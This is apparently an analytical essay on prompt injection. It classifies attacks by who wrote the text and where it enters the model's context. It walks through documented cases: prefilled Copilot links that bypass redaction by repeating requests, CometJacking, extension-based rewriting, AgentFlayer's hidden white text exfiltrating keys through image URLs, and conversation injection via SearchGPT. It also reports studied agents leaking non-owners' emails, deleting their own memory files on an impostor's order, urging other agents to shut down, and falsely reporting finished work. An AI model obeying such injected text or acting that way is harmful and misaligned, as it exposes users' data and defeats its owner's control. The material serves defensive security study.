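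Users and developers can lend quoted text only part of their authority. In another of OpenAI's examples, a shop's developer tells the model to adapt its style to a customer's quoted preferences but to ignore anything that would affect the substance of its answers. The preferences include a polite closing phrase and an instruction to grant any shipping discount the customer requests. The model should use the phrase and refuse the discount. Users also presumably cannot lend more authority than they have. If the developer of the email assistant had forbidden it to send financial documents outside the company, "do what this says" would not lift the ban, even if the user had read every line.

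Finally, suppose the user pastes the email and adds nothing, so every word in the user message comes from the organiser. OpenAI mentions pastes without comment, such as an error message from someone hoping for an explanation. The model should try to work out what the user wants. If that is unclear, it should offer a safe guess, state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. For the email, a short summary and a draft reply would be a reasonable guess. Sending the reply would not be, because the user has not given the email any authority.

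The assistant can tell that someone else wrote the email because it has a greeting, a signature and a sender. If the user had pasted only the sentence asking to move Thursday's meeting to ten, it would look exactly like an order from the user.

### Where the user's words end

Training cannot entirely remove this difficulty. One user may have copied the postscript about social security numbers without noticing it, while another may have typed it to send such messages to their own second account. As with the shop's two customers, the model receives the same message from both, so it cannot obey one user and protect the other.

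Quotation marks help only if the user includes them and the attacker cannot imitate them. An attacker who expects them can put a closing mark partway through the text, so that the rest appears to be outside the quotation. Programmers prevent this by *escaping*, which means rewriting such characters so that the text cannot end its own quotation. OpenAI notes that JSON and XML require this. A program can escape text every time, which a person pasting into a chat box will not do.

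The model is therefore left with a judgement under uncertainty, and a little arithmetic shows why OpenAI's advice to ask is often sound. Let q be the probability that the user really wants a given instruction carried out. Let L be the loss if the model obeys an instruction that the user did not want, M the loss if it ignores one that the user did want, and c the nuisance of a question. The expected losses are then:

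- obey: (1 − q)L
- ignore: qM
- ask: c

Asking is best when c is smaller than both other values. Suppose that q is 0.95, asking a question has a loss of 1 and ignoring a genuine request has a loss of 5. If the instruction is to answer in French, the loss from mistakenly obeying, L, might be 2. Obeying then has an expected loss of 0.1, so the model should answer in French. If the instruction is to send a bank statement, L might be 1,000, and obeying has an expected loss of 50. The model should then ask, even though it is 95% sure that the user meant the instruction. These numbers are invented, but the two circumstances that OpenAI singles out fit the formula, since q is lower when the user may not have noticed the instruction and L is higher when the effect is irreversible.

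The calculation assumes that the model can estimate q, but the attacker can influence that estimate. An instruction written in the first person, on the same subject and in the same tone as the user's earlier messages, is harder to suspect than one addressed to "AI assistants". Ye and colleagues found that text in a user's style can register as the user's even when markers label it as a tool result. Text pasted into a user message has no such markers to distinguish it from the user's own words.

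It also assumes that users think before they answer a question. OpenAI warns, in its rules on how far an assistant may act alone, that too many requests for confirmation could get users into the habit of confirming everything. The job seeker with the borrowed prompt would probably say yes if asked whether to follow it, because that is why they pasted it. A useful question would have to name the effect, by asking whether they want their telephone number put in a link to a website they have never heard of.

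A chat application could supply some of the information the model lacks. Browsers notify a page when a user pastes, so the application could record which part of a message was pasted and mark it for the model. This would help when the user has overlooked an instruction in the text or the copy has been altered, because the user wants the model to read the pasted part and not obey it. But the mark wouldn't show who wrote the text. Users also paste their own drafts, instructions from a notes file, and borrowed prompts they want the model to follow. An application that denied authority to all pasted text would refuse these users' genuine requests. If it let users restore that authority with a click, the job seeker would need only one more click to get the attacker's text followed.

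## Messages written or altered in the user's name

In some attacks, a third party writes part or all of the user message, and the application sends it as if the user had typed it. Unlike someone who pastes text, the user may not know that anything was added. The attacker can use a link that contains a ready-made prompt, a browser extension that writes in the message box, or a false web address that a browser treats as a typed request.

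### Links that contain a prompt

Many assistants accept a prompt in a web address. The prompt follows a parameter, often called q, at the end of the chat page's address, and the page puts it into the message box. Some assistants then wait for the user to press Enter, while others send the message at once.

Copilot Personal, Microsoft's assistant for consumers, used to send a prompt contained in a link as soon as the user opened the link. *Reprompt* (2026), by the data-security company Varonis, showed that an attacker could use this to steal data. The victim only had to click a link to Microsoft's own site. Copilot then carried out the attacker's prompt in the victim's logged-in session, and the theft continued even if the victim closed the chat.

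Copilot had two safeguards. It usually refused to open a web address without a good reason, and it could remove sensitive data from the address before opening it. Varonis got around the first safeguard with misleading wording. The second applied only to the initial request, so Varonis's prompt told Copilot to do everything twice. In one test, Copilot removed a secret phrase from its first request but included it in the second.

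The prompt also told Copilot to follow any instructions the attacker's server returned. The server then sent requests, one after another, for the user's local time, their location, what Copilot had learned about them and a summary of their last conversation. Someone who inspected the link would not have seen these later requests.

Under the channel test, this attack is direct at first and then indirect, because the opening instruction is in the user message and the later ones are in web responses, which are data segments. Under the position test, it is indirect throughout, because the same outsider wrote every instruction.

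Microsoft had patched the flaw by the time Varonis published its findings in January 2026. Varonis said then that business customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot were not affected. In June, however, it reported in *SearchLeak* (2026) that a similar link worked in that product's Enterprise Search, where the model treated search query text as instructions. One click could send an attacker the subject line of an email, which might contain a login code. Microsoft patched this flaw too. In *CoSnitch* (2026), Varonis described a third set of Copilot flaws, including another that let a link run a prompt automatically. Varonis told Microsoft about them in December 2025, and Microsoft patched them on 18 August 2026. Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone used CoSnitch in a real attack.

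Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser and its built-in assistant, responded differently to a similar report. In October 2025, the browser-security company LayerX described an attack on Comet called CometJacking. The attack began when a user opened a crafted link or another page redirected them to it. The link contained a prompt and a setting that made the assistant consult its memory instead of searching the web. LayerX built one link that copied a user's emails to LayerX's server and another that copied calendar invitations. Comet's checks on outgoing data did not stop this, because the prompt told the assistant to encode the data first.

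LayerX reported the attack to Perplexity on 27 August 2025. Perplexity replied that it could not identify any security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". That assessment is hard to defend if the demonstrations worked as LayerX describes, since a stranger could obtain the contents of a mailbox with one click.

Requiring users to press Enter does not fully protect them, because even a careful reader can approve a message that contains hidden instructions. Claude's website already had this requirement when Luz (2026), in *Claudy Day*, found that certain HTML tags in a link did not show in the message box, but Claude processed them once the user pressed Enter. Anthropic has fixed this.

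Luz's company then found that a link could open Claude's desktop application and submit a prompt without waiting for the user to press Enter (Oasis Security, *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme*). The application collapsed long messages, so an attacker could put harmless lines at the top and hide the rest. Anthropic changed the application so that the user has to send the prompt.

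With both fixes in place, a user who sends a prompt from a link has at least had the chance to read it. The case then resembles the prompt borrowed from a forum, which the user adopts as their own request.

### Buttons that ask for more than a summary

Some companies use such links for advertising. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found at least 50 distinct prompts designed to influence an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in 14 industries.

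In the typical case, a website has a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opens the visitor's assistant with a message that asks for a summary of the page and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All the prompts Microsoft found included an instruction meant to have a lasting effect, and all came from real businesses, including a security vendor. Several promoted sites that give health or financial advice. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools, such as CiteMET, a software package with ready-made code for the buttons.

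Microsoft counted only attempts and does not report how many people clicked or how often an assistant stored the instruction. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time. It also says the prompts run automatically after a click, but this cannot have been true of every assistant it lists, because one is Claude's website, where Luz's victims still had to press Enter.

Only part of the message is forged in these cases. The visitor asked for a summary by clicking the button, and the company added a second request. A model could detect that summarising an article does not require remembering who published it. But users also ask assistants to remember sources they like, so the added request is less suspicious than an order to send out a bank statement.

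A forged instruction can last if the assistant stores it. A forged request to remember something looks like a preference set by the user, and Damianakis and Psounis rank user-set preferences above memories that the system extracts automatically. Microsoft warns that assistants treat instructions planted in this way as legitimate preferences. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about malicious rules in general, which may return from memory as trusted guidance even if they came from an untrusted source. The result of the channel test would again change, from direct when the button fills the user message to indirect when a later session reads the stored memory.

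Microsoft avoids having to choose between the two labels by listing three separate routes into an assistant's memory: prefilled links, instructions embedded in documents, and prompts that users are tricked into pasting. It calls the embedded instructions "cross-prompt injection", its term for indirect injection. For the links, it cites MITRE's general entry on prompt injection rather than the entries for direct or indirect attacks.

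### Extensions that write in the message box

A browser extension is a small program that adds functions to a browser, such as ad blocking. Many extensions can read and change the pages a user visits. A chatbot's message box is part of its web page, so such an extension can read the user's message, add a hidden instruction and let the user send the result.

LayerX named this technique *Man-in-the-Prompt* and had published it by the end of July 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Browser Extensions Pose Serious Threat to Gen-AI Tools Handling Sensitive Data*, LayerX tested it against ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and DeepSeek. The attack only requires the user to have a malicious or compromised extension installed. LayerX says the extension needs no special permissions, but it must be able to run code in the page.

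*Man-in-the-Prompt* (Lombardo, 2025) describes the attack as rewriting messages that users are about to send. In both demonstrations in LayerX's *A New Vector for Prompt Injection Attacks*, however, a browser extension submitted its own questions. In the first, it received a question from the attacker's server, opened ChatGPT in a background tab, asked the question, sent the answer to an outside log and deleted the chat. In the second, it asked Gemini questions through the side panel in Google Workspace, Google's suite of email and office programs. This worked even when the panel was closed. LayerX told Google about the second attack, but its report doesn't mention a reply.

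An injection has to override somebody's instructions. An extension that adds a line to the user's message does this, because the model then does something other than what the user asked. If the extension instead opens its own chat, there is no user request to override, and the attack is more like using someone's account on a computer they left unlocked. This is impersonation but arguably not injection, unless the extension also gets the model to break the developer's rules.

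A stronger objection to both versions is that a malicious extension is ordinary malware, and whoever controls it can already read the pages the user opens. In the ChatGPT demonstration, the extension could have opened the user's old conversations and copied them without asking the model anything. On this view, the injection gives the attacker nothing new, and the remedy is to remove the extension.

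The usual reply is that the injection gives the attacker access that the malicious extension alone lacks. Gemini's side panel can reach the user's email, contacts and files, including files that colleagues have shared. An extension that can run code only in a word processor's pages cannot read the user's email itself, but it can prompt Gemini to read it.

The reply is weaker if the extension can run on every page, because it could then open the mailbox and read the messages itself. The objection is right that Gemini would give such an extension no new access, but Gemini would still make large-scale theft much easier. As LayerX points out, an attacker can ask for a list of all customers instead of extracting files one by one and searching them.

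Neither version of the objection applies to prefilled links. The attacker in Reprompt had no program on the victim's computer and could read the mailbox and the chat history only through the model.

### An address bar that takes a link for a request

In October 2025, OpenAI had just released Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in. Its address bar accepts both web addresses and requests to the model, so the browser has to decide which of the two the user has entered. Jordà (2025), in *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection*, written for the security company NeuralTrust, described how an attacker could exploit that decision:

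1. The attacker writes a string that begins like a web address but contains an error, followed by instructions in ordinary language.
2. The user copies it, for instance with a "Copy link" button on a web page, and pastes it into the address bar.
3. Atlas finds that the string is not a valid address and treats all of it as a request to the model.
4. The model follows the instructions as the user's own.

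In the demonstration, the model opened NeuralTrust's website, which shows that it followed the instruction but not that the instruction could do serious harm. Jordà also suggests, only as a possibility, that such a string could make the model delete the user's files from Google Drive. NeuralTrust found and publicized the flaw on the same day, 24 October, and its timeline records no response from OpenAI.

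This case is close to pasting, since the user puts the text into the browser, and the magazine Futurism contrasted it with "indirect" attacks for that reason. But a user who pastes an article into a chat knows that a model will read it. The Atlas user is trying to open a link and may not expect a model to be involved, yet the browser treats the text as a request, which the user never made.

This mechanism has the simplest remedy of the three. Jordà recommends that users choose explicitly between visiting an address and asking the model, and that the browser never switch from one to the other without telling them. The ambiguity lies in how the browser reads the string, so the browser can resolve it before the model receives anything.

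### Carried text and forged text

The five questions have these answers for the attacks above:

| | Link that steals data | Summary button | Rewriting extension | False web address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | The person who made the link | The company that promotes itself | The person who controls the extension | The person who made the false address |
| Carrier | The assistant's own software, after an unsuspecting click | The same software, after a click by a visitor who wants a summary | The extension, which exists to do this | The user, who believes it is an address, and the browser |
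| Slot | User message (in Reprompt, later instructions arrive in data segments) | User message, then stored memory | User message | User message |
| Author's authority | None | None over the visitor's assistant | None over the assistant, whatever the browser allows the extension to do | None |
| Who is harmed | The user, and people whose messages leak | The user, and competing companies | The user, and often their employer | The user |

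The channel test classifies the instruction that starts each attack as direct. The position test classifies it as indirect only if the definition of the user is corrected. If the user is the person whose request the model is carrying out, an attacker who writes the entire message counts as the user, and the attack is direct. The user is better defined as the person in whose name the application sends the request, normally the account holder. The attacker is then a third party in all four columns.

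A malicious extension fully fits the description of a direct attacker in Damianakis and Psounis's threat model, because it can write messages, read the replies and try again. Someone who writes a link gets only one message, like the stranger whose prompt a customer pastes.

Text that a user pastes from another person is *carried* text. In the attacks above, the text is *forged*, because the application presents another person's words as the user's own request. A rule against following instructions in quoted text can protect a user who pastes an article, provided that the model can tell where the article begins. The rule doesn't help when the whole message is forged, because the message has no quoted material to separate from the request. If the model treated the whole message as a quotation, it would have no request to answer.

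A forged user message can also give authority to text that would otherwise have none. Under OpenAI's rules, a user can give quoted material authority by saying so outside the quotation. The opening message in Reprompt did something similar when it told Copilot to follow the server's replies. OpenAI's rules do not govern Copilot, which is a Microsoft product, but the same trick threatens any system that lets users delegate their authority. Once an attacker has forged the user's permission, they can put the remaining instructions in a web page, and the model has apparent grounds for obeying them.

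Comparing an instruction with the user's request doesn't help either. Chang and colleagues classify indirect injections partly by how they relate to the task the user authorised, and they leave the user's direct instructions outside their taxonomy. In a fully forged message, the attacker has also written the task. If a request to search the mailbox for login codes is the only one the model has received, there is no user request for it to conflict with. The comparison is slightly more useful for the summary button, because the message still contains something the visitor wanted.

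The model can still ask for confirmation before it does something harmful. This may work against a link if the user is watching, because the real user would see the question and wonder why the assistant wants to send their email to a stranger. It is much less useful against an extension, which can write "yes" in the message box as easily as it wrote the request.

The application has more information than the model about how a message arrived. Cross-site request forgery is a similar problem on the web, in which a hostile page makes a visitor's browser send a command to another site where the visitor is logged in. That site can defend against this by putting a secret value in its forms and rejecting commands that lack it. A chat application can likewise record whether a prompt came from a link and hold it until the user has seen all of it. Varonis recommends treating prefilled prompts as untrusted,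 and Jordà recommends marking text to show whether the user typed it or the browser took it from a URL.

These measures are less effective against an extension, because it works inside the page where the user writes. Lombardo mentions digitally signing prompts so the receiver can check whether they were changed after signing. But if the page signs whatever is in the message box when the user presses Enter, an extension can change the text first, and the altered message will pass the check.

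## Documents and conversations with several authors

A personal chat account belongs to one person, so it is clear whose requests the model should carry out. Other systems take text from many people, and whether each person is a user or a third party depends on what the developer built the system to do with their text.

### The same email in two inboxes

Suppose a customer emails a furniture shop to change the delivery address on an order. If the email goes to a support inbox that a customer-service agent handles, the customer is the agent's user and the agent should make the change. If it goes to an employee whose assistant sorts incoming mail, the email is outside material, and the assistant should tell the employee about the request without changing the order.

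Suppose the email also asks for another customer's address, and the system supplies it. Under the position test, the attack on the service agent is direct and the attack on the inbox assistant is indirect, although the same person used the same words to get the same address.

The channel test is also hard to apply here, because the developer of the service agent may put each email in the user message or have the agent fetch it from the mailbox with a tool, which places it in a data segment. Tool results have no authority in Damianakis and Psounis's ranking, so an agent that fetched its emails this way and applied the ranking strictly would obey no customer requests. Its developer has to give the emails some authority in the system prompt, for example by telling the agent to do what senders ask about their own orders.

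A job applicant's role changes in the same way. The applicant is a third party when a recruiter's assistant reads the résumé and a user when a website scores it automatically. But what the applicant may ask for stays much the same. If the résumé states a preference for the Leeds office, the recruiter's assistant should report it and the website should send the application to Leeds. Neither system should obey a hidden instruction to rank the applicant first.

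An issue in a public code repository is harder to handle because its author wants somebody to act on it. An issue is a bug report or a request for a change, and on many projects anyone can file one. Chang and colleagues describe a documented attack that used an issue on GitHub, a code-hosting site. The issue looked like an ordinary problem, and a user asked an agent to investigate and fix it. The issue made the agent collect information from the user's private repositories and publish it in a pull request, a proposed code change that anyone could read.

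A good bug report includes steps for reproducing the fault, so the agent could not have ignored every instruction in the issue. It could have done only what the repair required, which did not include opening private repositories. But as Chang and colleagues point out, the malicious actions were part of the same GitHub workflow that the user had authorised, so they could look like part of the job.

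Some maintainers might prefer an agent that automatically starts work on every new issue. The person who files the issue then makes the only request, so the position test classifies the same attack as direct, even though that person still has no right to the private code.

### Four people and one document

Nadia asks her assistant to use a shared planning document, owned by Omar, to draft an email to suppliers. Priya, a colleague, has left a note at the top to use the prices in the second table because the first is out of date. Victor, another editor, has added an instruction for any assistant to copy emails about the project to an outside address, supposedly for the auditors.

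The assistant fetches the document with a tool, so both lines arrive in a data segment, and neither Priya nor Victor made the request. Victor's line is an indirect injection under both the channel test and the position test. But Priya's note has the same kind of author and the same position, so neither test can distinguish her helpful note from the attack, and both can classify an attack only after someone has recognised it.

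The authority test is whether the assistant gave a text more authority than its author has. Applying it requires knowing how much authority the editors have over Nadia's assistant, which the document's settings do not show. Omar gave Priya and Victor permission to change the text, but he could not give them permission to direct Nadia's assistant because he does not have it himself. Strictly speaking, neither editor has any authority over the assistant, so it should not obey either of them.

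Yet Nadia would be annoyed to find old prices in her email, which the assistant can avoid by using Priya's note as information. If Priya had written only that the first table was out of date, the draft would be the same, because Nadia wants current prices. If Victor had written only that the auditors wanted copies, the assistant would know what they supposedly wanted, but would still need Nadia's permission to send anything.

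Treating instructions as information does not protect Nadia from lies. Victor could write that the *second* table is out of date, and the assistant might put the wrong prices in the email. This would not be an injection under Damianakis and Psounis's definition, because the model would have relied on Victor's text as information, not treated it as an instruction. Nadia might have made the same mistake if she had read the document herself.

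In some versions of the example, a test gives no answer. Suppose Nadia had written a line in the document asking for copies of all supplier emails to go to the accounts department, and Victor changed only the address. Nadia decided that copies should be sent, but Victor decided who would receive them. The position test depends on whether the author is the user or a third party, and this sentence has one author of each kind. The document's edit history might show who wrote which words, but a reader can't tell from the finished sentence alone.

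If a developer copies the whole document into the system prompt so that a team's assistant always has it, Victor's line is in neither the user message nor a data segment, and the channel test cannot classify it.

For the authority test, suppose Victor is Nadia's manager. He may be entitled to tell her to send copies to the auditors, but that does not mean he can give the order to her assistant through a document she has not finished reading. The company would need a rule about this, and many companies presumably do not have one.

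### The document in the victim's Drive

In August 2025, the security company Zenity demonstrated an attack on ChatGPT's Connectors, a feature that lets the model search services such as a user's Google Drive. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes how the attacker hides instructions in a document, in tiny white letters on a white background. The victim then uploads the document to ChatGPT and asks for a summary.

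The hidden text imitates the end of the document, then continues in the first person as if the user were writing, saying they no longer want a summary and urgently need API keys from their Drive. The model searches the Drive and sends the keys to the attacker in an image URL, as in Samoilenko's clipboard attack.

OpenAI had prepared for this by having ChatGPT check the addresses of images before displaying them, and ChatGPT refused to load an image from Zenity's first server. Zenity then used an image stored on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which passed the check. Azure can log every request for a stored image, including any data in the address, so Zenity could read the keys in its own log.

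The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reports a version in which the attacker shares a Google Doc that contains hidden text. The document appears in the victim's Drive without the victim uploading anything. When the victim asks ChatGPT to summarise their last meeting with Sam, this harmless request can trigger the hidden text. According to The Decoder, the attack could extract only small amounts of data, not whole documents. OpenAI quickly patched the specific technique, but the underlying method remained possible.

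OECD's *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents* (2025), an entry in an AI incident monitor, describes the attack as requiring no user interaction, which is too strong. The victim has to ask ChatGPT a question, and in Zenity's account they also upload the file, though they do not have to click on anything suspicious. Zenity does not give a success rate.

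In the upload version, the user brings the hidden text into the context. In the sharing version, the attacker puts it in the Drive, and ChatGPT's search then brings it into the context. Both versions are indirect injections under both tests. But the hidden text is written to resemble a direct message from the user, which may help it succeed, given the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured.

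Zenity also warns that a malicious employee could put hidden instructions in every document they can access. A company that blocks documents from strangers would still let these through.

### When the sender is a colleague

Chang and colleagues deal with this problem by giving each injection a *source label*, one of nine properties in their scheme. The label records whether the system's own policy treats the text's source as trusted or untrusted. In their example, an agent reads a malicious instruction in an email while summarising a user's inbox. The policy labels the email untrusted if the sender is outside the organisation, but trusted if an attacker inside the organisation sends the same instruction.

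The channel and position tests classify both emails as indirect. The source label separates them because it depends on the policy, so the same email can get a different label under a different policy. A company that distrusted all email would give both the same label. Chang and colleagues could not label the attacks in AgentDojo and IPIArena, two collections used to test defences, because neither collection specifies whether the system trusts the source.

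The difference matters for security because some defences restrict what an agent can do under the influence of untrusted text. They can prevent an outsider's email from causing a payment, for example, but they do not apply to the insider's email. The company could extend the restrictions to everyone, but the agent would then be less useful because it often needs untrusted material to do its job, such as the amount on a supplier's invoice.

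Chang and colleagues limit any authority that a source receives to what the user's task and the system's policy allow, so a trusted label does not authorise every instruction in the text. Suppose a coworker emails the user to ask for details of the company's plans to go public. Even if the user has told the assistant to answer coworkers' questions, it may reply only if the policy allows this coworker to know about the plans.

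The label can also be wrong about who wrote the text. An outsider who takes over an employee's account or alters a trusted file can give an injection a trusted label. The label is still useful for choosing a defence, because it shows how the system will treat the text.

### Several people using one agent

An assistant in a group chat has several users at once. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual format for model input has only one role for all of them. The application puts everyone's messages into that role and adds names to show who said what.

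If one member of the group gets the assistant to reveal another member's private information, the injection is direct under both tests, because its author is a user and its text is in the user message. But the victim is also a user, whereas in the standard direct attack a user overrides the developer's instructions. The names that distinguish the attacker from the victim are ordinary text, so a member could imitate them inside a message unless the application prevented it.

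Yang and colleagues tested how well 26 models handle such groups. In one task, the model receives requests from people with different jobs and levels of authority, such as a chief executive who wants to stop developing a model and an engineer who wants to continue. It has to list which instructions it accepts. A higher-ranking person's instruction overrides a conflicting one from someone lower down, and the company's overall goals also count. If A is the set of instructions that the model accepts and V is the set that it should accept, the score is:

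F₁ = 2|A ∩ V| / (|A| + |V|)

Suppose a model should accept four instructions. If it accepts three of them and one it should refuse, its score is 6/8, or 75 out of 100. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each scored 96.9. GPT-5.2 scored 57.1, far below the older GPT-5.1 at 94.5.

The models also had to carry out the instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol did this correctly 94.2% of the time when people's requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted. This was a fairly easy version of the problem, because the model was always given each person's job and authority. In a real group chat, it might have only their names.

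In a second task, the model had to protect confidential information, such as a salary database that a human resources director could see but an engineer could not. Some unauthorised people falsely claimed to have permission. The researchers scored how well the model protected the information and how well it served the people entitled to it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but 60.4 for usefulness, so it failed many people it should have helped. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91.1 for privacy and 84.1 for usefulness. Its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 by the tenth, so a short test would have missed most of its failures.

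Yang and colleagues invented the companies and people in these tests, and another model played the users in the access task. They warn that the benchmark's fixed hierarchy should not be used as a model for real organisations, and recommend basing authority on explicit rules about ownership, delegation and consent. *Harness-MU* (2026), a design for agents with several users, does give each user a rank and a separate view of the context. A single rank helps when two instructions conflict, but it does not determine who may see the salary database, since a senior engineer may outrank a payroll clerk and still should not have access to it.

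In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents that each had one owner but could talk to many other people. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, which ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to tools and messaging services. The agents used Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and had their own email accounts, files and memory. They talked to people by email and on the chat service Discord, and could run commands on their own machines.

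The agents did most of what non-owners asked if it did not look harmful. One researcher pretended to urgently need some lost emails and asked for a list of messages received since the previous day. The agent returned 124 records with senders and subjects, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and later the contents of nine unrelated emails. Another agent refused to give a non-owner a social security number from an email, but included the number when asked for the email itself.

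The refusal suggests that the agent was judging whether a request sounded dangerous and giving too little weight to who made it. Shapira and colleagues argue that such agents lack a *stakeholder model*, a representation of whom they serve, who else is affected and what they owe each person.

These attacks also show that two reasonable definitions of the user can conflict. If the user is whoever made the request the agent is carrying out, the researcher who asked for the emails is a user and the attack is direct. If the user is the agent's owner, the researcher is a third party and the attack is indirect, even though they sent the request straight to the agent. The second definition was useful for forged messages, but a non-owner on Discord can make a request without impersonating anyone.

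One researcher impersonated the owner by changing their Discord display name to the owner's. In the channel where they had already been talking, the agent noticed that the account's permanent ID had not changed and refused to obey. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent could not see the earlier conversation. There the agent accepted the false name without checking the ID, which was still available, and followed an order to delete the files that held its memory and settings.

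Another researcher persuaded an agent, in conversation, to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to save a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added "holidays" with special rules of behaviour. When the researcher reminded the agent to check the date, it followed the new rules and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also removed people from the server because their names were in a table of banned members.

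Under the channel test, this attack began as direct and became indirect when the agent read the edited document. The document would also have been hard to label by author, because the agent had helped write the original. The agent later obeyed rules that differed from the ones it had accepted, and no one had asked the owner to approve the changes.

Other attempts failed. One agent refused hostile instructions in encoded text and images, as well as more than 14 variations on false administrator tags. Two agents rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts, but they checked this claim by asking the Discord account that the impostor supposedly controlled.

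Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that such failures can happen and did not estimate how often they do. They also used early software and gave the agents very broad permissions. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) counted similar failures on fixed tasks. In runs that contained a trap, OpenClaw kept the user's trust 74% of the time, compared with 94% for another agent, Fo. The figure combines several kinds of failure, including false reports of finished work, so it does not measure how often OpenClaw obeyed the wrong person.

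### Instruction files in code repositories

Most documents contain material for a model to read, but some contain instructions it is supposed to follow. Many code repositories have a file of standing instructions for coding agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found at least one of these at the top level of 6,006 of 22,854 popular, active repositories (26.3%). As *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) explains, a coding agent adds the contents of AGENTS.md to its prompt at the start of a session and keeps them there throughout.

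Whether these files are instructions or data depends on the system that reads them. The researchers who counted them also used language models to analyse their contents, and told those models to treat every file as data. A rule such as "run the tests before every commit" is therefore an instruction to a coding agent but data to the researchers' models.

An instruction file's folder can affect where its text ends up in an agent's context. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Mistral Vibe puts a top-level AGENTS.md in its prompt but adds files from subfolders only when it reads something there. Hermes adds instruction files from subfolders to its tool results. A contributor's hostile line could therefore end up among an agent's standing instructions if it is in the top folder, but in a data segment if it is one folder down. The channel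 test could give different answers in the two cases, although the contributor and the intended effect are the same.

The position test gives a steadier answer. The developer who runs the agent is its user, and a contributor is a third party, whether they add a hostile line or a useful rule. But the agent is meant to obey the useful rule and not the hostile line, because the project's authority covers one and not the other. A project can reasonably decide how to format its code and which tests to run, but it has no right to make an agent send it a developer's private keys, even if every maintainer approves the instruction.

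Coding agents are built to handle some of these differences. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists separate instruction files for an organisation, a user and a project, and a private file for one user's preferences in that project. Contributors share only the project file through version control, which tracks changes to the code. A setting can make Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ignore all of these files at launch except the organisation's.

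The default rules also create a way to remove instructions. If there is no CLAUDE.md, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md, but once someone adds a CLAUDE.md, it reads only that file. The census found 2,566 repositories with an AGENTS.md and no CLAUDE.md at the top level. In such a repository, a contributor could make Claude Code stop reading the maintainers' rules, including any about security, by adding a short CLAUDE.md that contains no hostile instructions.

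Other agents check the files before using them. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, loads them only from folders that the user trusts. This helps with a stranger's repository, but it treats everyone who contributed to a trusted folder alike. Hermes scans each file for patterns typical of prompt injection and blocks the entire file if it finds one. A hostile line could pass if it reads like an ordinary project rule. If the scan does catch one, the developer also loses all the legitimate rules in that file.

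Reading the file does not always reveal every instruction in it either. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on a *skill*, a set of instructions that a user installs for an agent. The attacker took a legitimate skill on security practices and added instructions in characters that people cannot see but Claude can read. When the user invoked the skill, Claude received the hidden instruction to run a command of the attacker's choosing. Chang and colleagues label the source as trusted because the user had accepted the skill, but the user had not knowingly accepted that instruction.

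Text can also change after a user has accepted it. OpenCode, another coding agent in *Harness Engineering*, can load instruction files from web addresses. Whoever controls such an address could later replace the instructions, much as the researcher changed the agent's constitution.

During a code review, an agent can obey a text before anyone has accepted it. Suppose a contributor proposes a change to AGENTS.md, and a maintainer asks a coding agent to review it. If the agent starts in a folder that contains the proposed version, it loads the contributor's text as instructions. An instruction to approve the change could then influence the review meant to catch it. The maintainer can avoid this by having the agent take its instructions from the version the project has already accepted and read the proposed version only as data.

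## Text that one model writes and another reads

Many applications use several models, or call one model repeatedly, and include the output of one call in the context of the next. If a model has read a hostile web page, its output can carry the attacker's instruction into later calls, even though a model inside the system wrote the words.

Model-written text commonly enters a context in five ways:

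- A *sub-agent's report*. A main model, often called the orchestrator, hands part of a task to another model and reads the result.
- A *message from a peer agent*, which works alongside the reader and not under its direction.
- A *summary* of earlier conversation. When the history grows too long for the context, the application has a model replace the older messages with a short account of them.
- A *stored memory*, which a model saved in an earlier session.
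- The assistant's *own previous turn*. A chat application sends the conversation to the model again with each new message, including the model's earlier replies.

*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) describes how contaminated information spreads through shared channels, summarisation and persistent memory. The attacker needs no access to any of these. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that a compromised agent relays the attack through its normal communication interface.

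Stored memories and reports from sub-agents count as data segments, but the formula of Damianakis and Psounis has no term for the assistant's own turns. An earlier reply is not the system prompt, the user message or material supplied for reading, so the channel test has no label for an instruction found there. Summaries have no fixed place either, because a developer can put one in the system prompt, at the start of a user message or in a separate block.

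### A blog comment in ChatGPT's own reply

Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) describes an attack that passed through several of these places. Tenable, a security company, concluded from its experiments that ChatGPT delegated opening web pages to another model, whose output identified it as SearchGPT and which had no access to the user's memories or conversation. A hostile page could therefore manipulate SearchGPT but could not extract the user's private data from it.

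Tenable got around this separation with a technique it named *conversation injection*:

1. An attacker leaves a comment containing an instruction under a blog post.
2. A user asks ChatGPT to summarise the post, and SearchGPT reads the page, including the comment.
3. SearchGPT obeys the comment and ends its summary with a new instruction, this time for ChatGPT.
4. The summary enters the conversation as ChatGPT's reply.
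5. The user sends another message. ChatGPT reads the conversation again, finds the instruction on its own side and follows it.

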